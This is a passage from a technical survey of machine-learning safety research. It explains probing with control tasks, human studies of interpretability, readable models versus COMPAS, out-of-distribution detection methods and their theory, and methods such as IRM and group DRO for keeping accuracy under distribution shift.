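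To train such a probe, researchers run the model on sentences in which people have already labelled every word with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They store the activations h for each word and leave the model itself unchanged. Then they train a linear probe,

probabilities = softmax(Ah + b)

where A contains one row of weights for each tag. Multiplying a row by h and adding that tag's constant from b gives the tag a score, and softmax turns the 45 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only A and b. Finally, the researchers test the probe on sentences that it has not seen. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 97.2% of the tags right.

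This suggests that ELMo's activations represent parts of speech, but the probe might have learned the task itself. If it can identify the word "table" from the activations, it can simply memorise that "table" is usually a noun. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. They called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

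| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden neurons was so good at memorising that its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 96.6% accurate, slightly less than one on the first layer and barely more than one on an untrained network, which reached 96.3%. But the second-layer probe had a selectivity of 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, so it probably relied less on recognising individual words.

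Control tasks have a weakness too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe's own ability. Random tags are easier to learn from activations that identify each word clearly, so low selectivity may partly reflect what the model represents.

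A more basic limitation is that a model may represent a property without using it. One way to test this, known as amnesic probing, is to remove what the probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If the probe reads the property along a direction w, researchers replace the activations h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which deletes the part of h that lies along w. With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). If the model then does worse at a task, the deleted information probably mattered, although the deletion may also have damaged something else. If nothing changes, the model may still use the property, because it may represent it in more than one place.

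Of these early tools, probes have become especially important for safety. Barez and colleagues list them among the most widely used methods for analysing networks and recommend them for comparing layers, auditing models for sensitive information and generating hypotheses to test in other ways. A probe used only to flag a behaviour does not need to show what caused it, and developers now run probes on frontier models. Researchers also still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted them for activations from different points in a language model's written reasoning. It assigned random labels to positions in the reasoning rather than to words, because a probe might succeed just by detecting how far the reasoning had got.

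### Do explanations help people?

Tests on networks cannot show whether an explanation helps a person. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", and wanted researchers to measure it. They thought some systems could do without explanations, such as postal code sorting, where mistakes do little harm, and aircraft collision avoidance, which is tested well enough for people to trust it. They argued that explanations matter when developers cannot fully specify what they want, such as safety, since nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail.

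They proposed three levels of evaluation. The most convincing is to test explanations on the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. An easier option is to give people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from its explanation. The easiest involves no people and relies on a proxy measure, such as the number of rules in a model, which is informative only if earlier experiments have shown that people understand models with fewer rules better. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), research on language models rarely included tests on real tasks.

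*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that used simplified tasks with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see its weights. All versions made the same predictions for every apartment but one, so differences in participants' behaviour came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

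In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they didn't follow its predictions more closely than other participants did, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at catching a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a small one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the weights stayed closer to that price than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices, but not in a third, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In a fourth, it happened again unless a message warned people that the apartment was unusual.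 The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and they suggest training a separate model to flag unusual cases.

The study tested members of the public using readable linear models, not saliency maps or LIME. Experts with more time might do better. The researchers themselves designed the three-bathroom apartment after reading the weights and noticing that the model overvalued bathrooms, which would have been harder with a black box.

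### Models simple enough to read

Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, developers should avoid the problems with post-hoc explanations by using models that people can read. She said these models are often no less accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests, although many researchers assumed they would be. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped much more, because it revealed errors in the data.

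Her main example is a rival to COMPAS with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if someone is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, for example, each extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 items wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

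Rudin suggested banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. She also suggested a milder requirement that companies report how accurate the readable alternatives are. She admitted that readable models can take a lot of computation and expertise to build, and that companies have little reason to develop them, because it is hard to charge for a model made up of three rules that anyone can copy.

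Lipton had already questioned some of the assumptions behind this position. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very long list of rules, may be harder to follow than a small neural network. Individual weights can also be misleading. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immune systems. He also worried that doctors might reject a more accurate model just because they could not read it, which could harm patients. That worry does not apply to Rudin's proposed ban, which covers only cases where a readable model is equally accurate. The apartment experiments are a bigger problem for her position, because they suggest that even a model with two inputs may not help people catch its mistakes.

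Rudin's argument also depends on the kind of data. She granted that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but thought developers could build some forms of it into image classifiers without losing accuracy. Nobody has found a model that is short enough to read and as accurate as speech recognisers or language models.

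## 2016 to 2022: detecting inputs unlike the training data

People can use a network more safely without understanding it if something warns them when an input is unlike the training data. Amodei and his co-authors asked for such warnings in "Concrete Problems" in June 2016. Later that year, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a very simple method in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", usually shortened to OOD detection, and with showing how to test detectors on existing datasets.

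### The highest probability as a warning

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score called a logit. Softmax turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector flags an input if the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class is below a threshold. It needs no extra training and works with almost any classifier.

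They tested the detector on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks. On photographs of scenes from another dataset, the network's average confidence was 72%. That is much too high for images that belong to none of its classes, but CIFAR-10 photographs usually got even higher values, so the detector could still separate the two groups fairly well. A classifier of handwritten digits was 91% confident on average on random noise. The probabilities are therefore more useful for ranking inputs than for estimating how likely the network is to be right.

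### How researchers compare detectors

Every detector needs a threshold, and a stricter one catches more unfamiliar inputs but also raises more false alarms. One common measure, AUROC, doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The detector scored 95% on the scene photographs. It scored only 61% at detecting weblog text given to a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, where the unfamiliar inputs were much more similar to the training data.

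Another measure fixes the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then counts the share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. Papers call this FPR95, and it is the detector's miss rate when 5% of familiar inputs trigger false alarms. Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, though in use this strongly affects the share of alarms that are false. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and that the detector has a miss rate of 33%. It catches 134 of the 200 but also flags 490 of the 9,800 familiar inputs, so nearly four out of five alarms are false. A third measure, AUPR, does depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. It summarises the trade-off between the share of alarms that are correct and the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector catches.

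### Why confidence can rise as inputs get stranger

Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives an input the logits (4, 1, 0). The top probability is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 58.3 ≈ 0.94

If an input less like the training data doubles the logits to (8, 2, 0), the top probability rises to about 0.997, so the network becomes more confident on a less familiar input.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in a very common type of network. Its neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same neurons stay above zero, the whole network reduces to a linear formula,

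logits = Vx + a

Each pattern of active neurons has its own V and a, which apply in one region of the input space. There are finitely many regions, so as α grows, the scaled input αx eventually stays in one region. There, the gap between the top logit and the others grows linearly with α, and the top probability approaches 100%. This holds for almost every direction, unless two classes have identical weights in that region.

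The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. But Hein and colleagues also tried the construction in practice, multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident. This typically took a factor of about 8. When they then forced the pixels back into the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

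A popular correction called temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant T, which developers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out examples. With T = 2, the logits (8, 2, 0) become (4, 1, 0) again and confidence falls back to 0.94. But an input with logits (16, 4, 0) still gets a confidence of 0.997. For any fixed T, large enough logits give a confidence near 1, so no threshold on the top probability can catch these inputs.

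### Using the logits and activations

Softmax discards some information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. The logits (4, 1, 0) and (10, 7, 6) produce exactly the same probabilities. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, kept the overall size of the logits by calculating an energy score:

E(x) = −log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

An input with lower energy is treated as more similar to the training data. In one example, a CIFAR-10 network gave a familiar photograph a confidence of 1.00 and a photograph of a house number 0.99. These confidences are almost indistinguishable, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

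Liu and colleagues argue that energy also has a better theoretical basis, since training lowers it on familiar inputs. Familiar inputs do tend to have lower energy in practice, but ordinary training does not guarantee this, because the usual classification loss also depends only on differences between logits. Adding the same number to all the logits for an input therefore changes its energy but not its loss. Energy also fails in the example above, where doubling the logits lowers it from −4.07 to −8.00 and so makes the stranger input look more familiar.

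A different approach is to measure how far an input's activations are from those of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculated the average activations μ_c for each class c and a matrix Σ that describes how activations vary around these averages. For an input with activations h, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

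d(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The matrix makes the distance depend on how much each activation normally varies. Suppose two activations vary independently, one typically by 1 and the other by 10. A difference of 5 from the average adds 25 to the score for the first activation but only 0.25 for the second. This kind of score can also catch inputs that confidence misses, because activations that keep growing usually end up far from every class average.

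Lee and colleagues compared their method with ODIN, an earlier detector that rescales the logits and slightly alters each input to bring out differences in confidence. On a network trained on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, ODIN caught 45.6% of scene photographs and their method caught 90.9%, at a 5% false alarm rate. Much of the improvement came from additions to the basic formula. In another test, which used a CIFAR-10 network, measuring distance only in the last layer caught 54.5% of house-number images. Slightly altering the inputs first raised this to 92.3%, and also combining several layers raised it to 96.4%.

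*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that the method worked about as well without class labels, when it measured distance from a single average of all the training data. This suggests that its success has little to do with how confident the classifier is.

### Training on sample outliers

Developers can also show a network examples of what it should find unfamiliar. One version of the training loss is

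classification loss on training examples + λ × average of log(highest probability) on outliers

The second term penalises confidence on the outliers, and λ sets how much this matters. Hein and colleagues used random noise as outliers. Dan Hendrycks and others used large collections of real images in a method called outlier exposure. Liu and colleagues designed an energy version, which pushes energy below one limit on training images and above another on outliers. They compared the methods on a CIFAR-10 network and six unfamiliar datasets, none of which they used in training:

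| Detector | Average miss rate at 5% false alarms | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Energy | 33.0% | 91.9% |
| Highest probability, after outlier exposure | 8.5% | 98.3% |
| Energy, after energy training on outliers | 3.3% | 98.9% |

Scoring inputs by energy instead of probability cuts the miss rate by 18 points but hardly changes AUROC, which also reflects thresholds that nobody would use. Training on outliers helps much more than changing the scoring formula.

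How well this works depends on the choice of outliers. When Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise, its miss rate for house numbers fell from 78% to 12%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Its miss rate for CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like its training data, stayed at about 71%. A network trained on plain noise also still had 98.5% average confidence on noise adjusted to make it as confident as possible. Training on adjusted noise reduced this to 11%.

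Suitable outliers can also be hard to find. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that detects faults in industrial machines from their sound. Recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, but faults are rare, so recordings of them are few and lack variety.

### Likelihoods that favoured the wrong images

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that generative models can fail completely at detecting inputs unlike their training data. They had seemed a natural choice for this task because they estimate how probable an input is, which classifiers are not trained to do. The idea was to train a generative model on the same data as the classifier and reject any input to which it assigned a low probability.

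A generative model called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers, which it had never seen, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the photographs 3.464, where a lower figure means a more likely image. Each image consists of 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, and the model gave a typical house number a likelihood about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The same thing happened with two other types of generative model, and with a model trained on pictures of clothes, which assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference.

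Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, meaning that their pixels have roughly the same average values but vary less. Similarly, if the training data follow a wide bell curve centred on zero, new inputs close to zero fall near its peak and get a high likelihood. The mathematical argument is approximate and covers only a restricted form of Glow, but it correctly predicts that turning images greyer, which reduces their variation, raises their likelihood.

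The most likely inputs can be unlike the training data because, in thousands of dimensions, the most likely point may be one that almost never occurs. For example, if each of 3,072 numbers follows a standard bell curve, the most likely point is the one where they are all zero, yet nearly every random draw lies about √3,072, or 55, units away from it. Later methods therefore often test whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, instead of whether it is high.

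### Ensembles and calibration under shift

Researchers can also use a deep ensemble, in which they train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and average the networks' probabilities. The networks should agree on inputs where the training data determine the answer, but they may disagree on others. If one network is 99% sure that an image shows a cat and another is 99% sure that it shows a dog, the average is about 50% for each, and a threshold on confidence catches the image. Like the agreement formula in "Concrete Problems", this method fails if all the networks make the same mistake.

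Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether ensembles and other methods keep confidence accurate when the inputs change. They distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each. For each distorted test set, they sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

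If half the answers have 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have 60% confidence and are right 60% of the time, the error is 5 percentage points.

Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortions became stronger, whichever method the researchers used. The table shows the calibration error in percentage points for the median distorted test set and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the distorted sets exceeded:

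| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. Dropout here means averaging many runs of one network with some of its neurons randomly switched off. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test images and mild distortions, but its error rose sharply as the distortions got stronger. On ad-click data, it made calibration under shift worse.

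Ensembles did best overall. Their larger number of neurons does not fully explain this, because doubling the number of filters (the units that scan an image for patterns) in ordinary and dropout networks did not improve their results under medium or strong distortions. An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times as much computation and storage as one network. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but even five require a lot of computation and storage when the model is very large.

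Ovadia and colleagues also tested inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier was trained on. Unlike a blurred photograph, such an input has no correct label for the classifier to choose. They trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. Ensembles again did best, but even they were right less than 65% of the time when they were at least 90% confident.

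### When detection can be learned

All these results come from particular datasets, and a detector that works on several of them may fail on another. From 2022, Zhen Fang and others studied whether any method could be guaranteed to work. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) found a condition that any learnable detection problem must meet, and used it to prove that detection is impossible in several settings. They also found that some of the assumptions behind these proofs may not hold in practice.

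In this theory, familiar inputs come from one distribution and unfamiliar inputs from another. The learner gets examples only from the first, but has to tell familiar and unfamiliar inputs apart when they are mixed. Its detector therefore has to work for every possible kind of unfamiliar input. If some inputs can come from either distribution, no detector can always be right about them.

Assuming that the two distributions never overlap does not guarantee that a detector can learn to tell them apart. Fang and others had shown this for detectors of limited complexity, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proved it for detectors of any kind. An input that does not appear among the training examples may be unfamiliar, or it may be of a familiar kind that is rare, and the learner cannot tell which from the training data. However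 many examples the learner collects, such inputs are still common enough to matter under some possible distributions.

Detection becomes possible if there is a gap of known size τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The learner can accept every input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it raises fewer false alarms as the training examples cover more of the familiar region.

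Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of guarantee. In the weaker one, the learner eventually stops with an accurate detector, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need. In the stronger one, a fixed number is enough for every distribution that meets the assumptions:

| What is known about the inputs | Weaker guarantee | Stronger guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap | No | No |
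| There is a gap of at least τ between them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has limited size |
| They do not overlap, and one of the distributions has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has limited size |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex, with no holes or dents | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | No, even if the region has limited size |

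They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem: no fixed number of examples is enough to learn a reliable detector if arbitrarily large sets of inputs could be divided into familiar and unfamiliar in every possible way and nothing is known about how common each input is. A detector always relies on some assumption about what unfamiliar inputs are like, and inputs that violate it can go undetected.

Even when a guarantee exists, it may require too many examples to be practical. If the familiar inputs fill a square ten times as wide as the gap, a few dozen well-placed examples can cover it. A ten-dimensional cube of the same width takes billions, and a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. It helps that real photographs occupy only a tiny part of that space. Measuring distance between activations also helps if the network has learned to place different kinds of input far apart. Garov and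 Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because the data have convenient properties like these. That would explain the good results, but it doesn't guarantee that the detectors will work on new kinds of input.

### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response is to abstain. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that a language system could notify the user that it cannot produce an output. However, abstaining also withholds answers that would have been right.

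The system can also ask a person. In a simple model, this is worthwhile when

(1 − probability of being right) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

If a mistake is 20 times as bad as having a person check an answer, the system should ask for a check whenever its chance of being right is below 95%. This rule relies on the system's confidence being accurate, and distribution shift makes it less accurate. In the bacteria test, answers with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time, so acting on them unchecked would be, on average, more than seven times as bad as checking them. Many of those answers could still pass the 95% threshold.

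Asking people also takes their time and attention. The detector with a miss rate of 33% would send them 624 cases out of 10,000, of which 490 would be false alarms. People who see mostly false alarms may stop taking any alarm seriously. Raising the threshold would reduce the workload, but the detector would then miss more of the 200 unfamiliar inputs than the 66 it already misses.

When there is no time to ask, a system can switch to a cautious policy, as "Concrete Problems" suggested, or rely on other sensors, as Hein and colleagues suggest. Even a low rate of false alarms may then be too high. If a vehicle checks its camera ten times a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average. Developers could require several alarms in a row, but this delays the response to a real one. The fallback also has to be safe in the unfamiliar situation. For example, stopping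 is usually safe for a warehouse robot, but not for a car on a level crossing.

### What large pretrained models changed

Most of the detectors described so far used networks trained on one fairly small dataset. Developers now often start from a large model already trained on a huge collection of images or text. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested whether the activations of such models are good enough for OOD detection without class labels or retraining, in 59 combinations of model and task.

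They compared two very different detectors, the Mahalanobis distance from a single average and ReSCOPED, which trains a small additional network to estimate whether an input's activations are typical of the familiar data. With weaker models, the better detector depended on the dataset, but with the strongest image and language models, both worked well and the difference between them was negligible.

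One of the hardest standard tests is to recognise CIFAR-10 photographs as unfamiliar when the familiar data are CIFAR-100, because the two collections look so similar. Hein and colleagues' ordinary network had an AUROC of 72% and a miss rate of 86% on this pair. ReSCOPED, using the activations of the large image model DINOv3-L, reached an AUROC of 94.3%, close to the results of models retrained for the task. Training its extra network takes two minutes on one graphics processor, and checking a prompt to the language model Qwen3-4B adds about 5.4 milliseconds before the model starts its answer, so ReSCOPED could also screen conversations with language models.

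This is real progress on a problem that looked hard to solve in 2018, but it addresses a slightly different question. The detector learns what is normal for one task, such as classifying CIFAR-100, from a model that has probably seen many images similar to the "unfamiliar" ones. Good results on such tests are weaker evidence that the detector can catch inputs that are also new to the large model, because the model's activations may not separate those inputs from familiar ones.

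The choice of detector can still matter a lot. Hofmann and colleagues worked with a language model trained to summarise BBC news articles. Such models sometimes fail on articles from another publisher, for example by giving "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. Earlier detectors averaged the activations for all the words in a text, which can hide what is unusual. If a familiar text has two words with activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar text has (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both average to (0, 0).

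Hofmann and colleagues' detector learns which words to give more weight. At a 5% false-alarm rate, its average miss rate on four kinds of unfamiliar text was 4.7%, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method and 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance computed on the averages. On English-to-French translation, the same approach reduced the miss rate only from 77.1% to 70.4%, so it still accepted most of the unfamiliar text.

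## 2018 to 2022: keeping accuracy when the data change

A detector can stop a system from acting on an unfamiliar input, but someone still has to supply the answer. Other researchers tried to keep networks accurate when the data change, and began by asking why accuracy falls.

### Cues that work only in training

Networks often learn shortcuts, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. In the usual example, a network learns to tell cows from camels by classifying the landscape, because most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. The network then fails when a photograph shows a cow on a beach.

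In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built a dataset with a known shortcut. The task was to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a network using shape alone could be right at most 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits red or green, so that colour matched the label in 80% of one set of training images, 90% of another, and only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network got 87.4% of the training images right but 17.1% of the test images. Training had worked as intended, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did.

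*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere. If every cow in the data stands on grass, a network that recognises cows by their shape and one that recognises them by the grass get the same score, and the random starting weights may determine which one training produces. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of an image classifier that differed only in such random choices. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on some kinds of distorted image.

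The two problems need different remedies. On the coloured digits, a network that ignores colour has a lower training score, so developers have to change what training rewards. When the training procedure is only underspecified, a more robust network is just as accurate on the original data, and developers can look for one with extra tests.

### What would guarantee accuracy after a shift

In 2010 Shai Ben-David and others proved a bound on how badly a classifier can do after a shift, which Zhao explains in detail. It calls the training distribution the source and the distribution in use the target. For any classifier h of a given type,

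target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ\*

The term ½d is half the "divergence" between the domains. It is the largest possible difference between how often two classifiers of that type disagree on source inputs and how often the same two disagree on target inputs. The last term, λ\*, is the lowest total of source and target error that any single classifier can achieve.

To prove the bound, let h\* be the classifier that achieves λ\*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. If the source error is 3%, ½d is 10% and λ\* is 4%, the target error is at most 17%.

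Each term, when small, rules out one cause of failure. If the source error is small, the network has learned its original task. If ½d is small, two classifiers that agree in training cannot differ much in use, which removes the danger of underspecification. If λ\* is small, the right answers have changed little enough that a single classifier can suit both domains.

The bound is hard to use in practice. Developers can estimate ½d from unlabelled inputs, but estimating λ\* requires labelled inputs from actual use, which they usually lack. With large networks, ½d can also be close to 100%. If a network could learn to tell photographs from cartoons, then some pair of networks agrees on nearly all photographs and disagrees on nearly all cartoons, and the bound guarantees nothing. The trained network may still do well on cartoons, since the bound is only an upper limit on its error.

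The bound inspired domain-adversarial training, which adds a second classifier that predicts from the activations which domain an input came from, and trains the main network to make this prediction difficult. Zhao warns that this can reduce d while increasing λ\*. Suppose 10% of patients in one hospital have a disease and 50% in another. If the activations have the same distribution in both hospitals, any classifier that uses them diagnoses the disease in the same share of patients in each, so its two error rates must add up to at least 40%.

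### Training for the worst group

Developers who know which cue is likely to mislead a network can use that knowledge. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, divides the training examples into groups and minimises

the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss on group g

instead of the average loss on all examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and a network's average loss on any mixture of the four cannot be higher than its loss on the worst one.

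They ran similar tests on photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was the answer and gender the misleading cue, and on pairs of sentences that may contradict each other, where words such as "never" were the misleading cue. The table shows accuracy on the worst group of test examples:

| Training method | Waterbirds | Celebrities | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
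| Group DRO, full length | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Group DRO on its own did little for two of the three datasets. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, so minimising the worst loss is no different from minimising the average. Stopping training early prevents such a close fit. Performance in one group then has to be traded against performance in another, and group DRO favours the worst group. Compared with full-length ordinary training, group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 47 points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points.

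One network trained on Waterbirds was 15.4 percentage points less accurate on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but 1.0 point less accurate for the largest. To help small groups, Sagawa and colleagues suggest adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant the developer chooses. A group with 100 times as many examples gets a tenth as much added to its loss.

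Group DRO requires someone to label the group of every training example, but not the groups of inputs the model receives in use. It protects only groups in the training data, so its guarantee would not cover photographs of waterbirds in a zoo enclosure.

### Looking for cues that hold everywhere

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to find reliable cues without anyone having to name the misleading ones. It needs training data from several environments, such as photographs from different countries. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the link between grass and cows varies, but a cow's shape identifies it in both. IRM searches for a representation of the input, Φ, for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

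Searching for such a representation directly is difficult, so the practical version minimises

the sum over environments e of [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ produces the prediction itself and Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The second part penalises a nonzero slope, which means that multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in that environment. On the coloured digits, a network that relies on colour should be more confident where colour is right 90% of the time than where it is right 80% of the time. No single scale suits both environments, so the network is penalised. IRM got 66.9% of the test images right, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training and 73.0% for a network that saw the digits only in grey.

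Later analyses made these results seem less promising. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a mathematical model with unlimited data from each environment. If everything is linear, IRM finds the reliable cues when there are more training environments than dimensions along which the misleading cues vary. With fewer environments, it also uses misleading cues. The condition is hard to meet because complex data such as images would normally have many more of these dimensions than environments.

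IRM does worse in the non-linear case. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that some networks almost minimise the IRM objective and look nearly ideal on the training data, yet behave like ordinary networks in environments sufficiently far from the training ones. Their accuracy is close to zero when the misleading cues reverse, which is the situation IRM was designed to handle.

The practical penalty has a separate flaw: it checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help, not whether another classifier would do better. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple case where this matters. Shape matches the label 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments but 10% of the time in the test. The test loss is 0.18 for the ideal version of IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training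 and 0.38 for the practical version. All three give the same yes-or-no answers, so the losses differ only because of the confidence of the predictions, which depends even more on colour in the practical version than in ordinary training. The paper also shows that the practical version can fail even with infinitely many training environments.

Both versions also depend on which environments the developer chooses. If 90% of cows stand on grass in every country that supplied photographs, grass looks like as reliable a cue as the cow's shape.

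### DomainBed: a fair comparison

By 2020 there were dozens of methods for coping with new domains, but their inventors had tested them under different conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods, including ordinary training, on seven image datasets. In one dataset, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers trained on all domains but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. They tried the same number of settings for each method. They trained 45,900 networks in total, using a test suite they called DomainBed.

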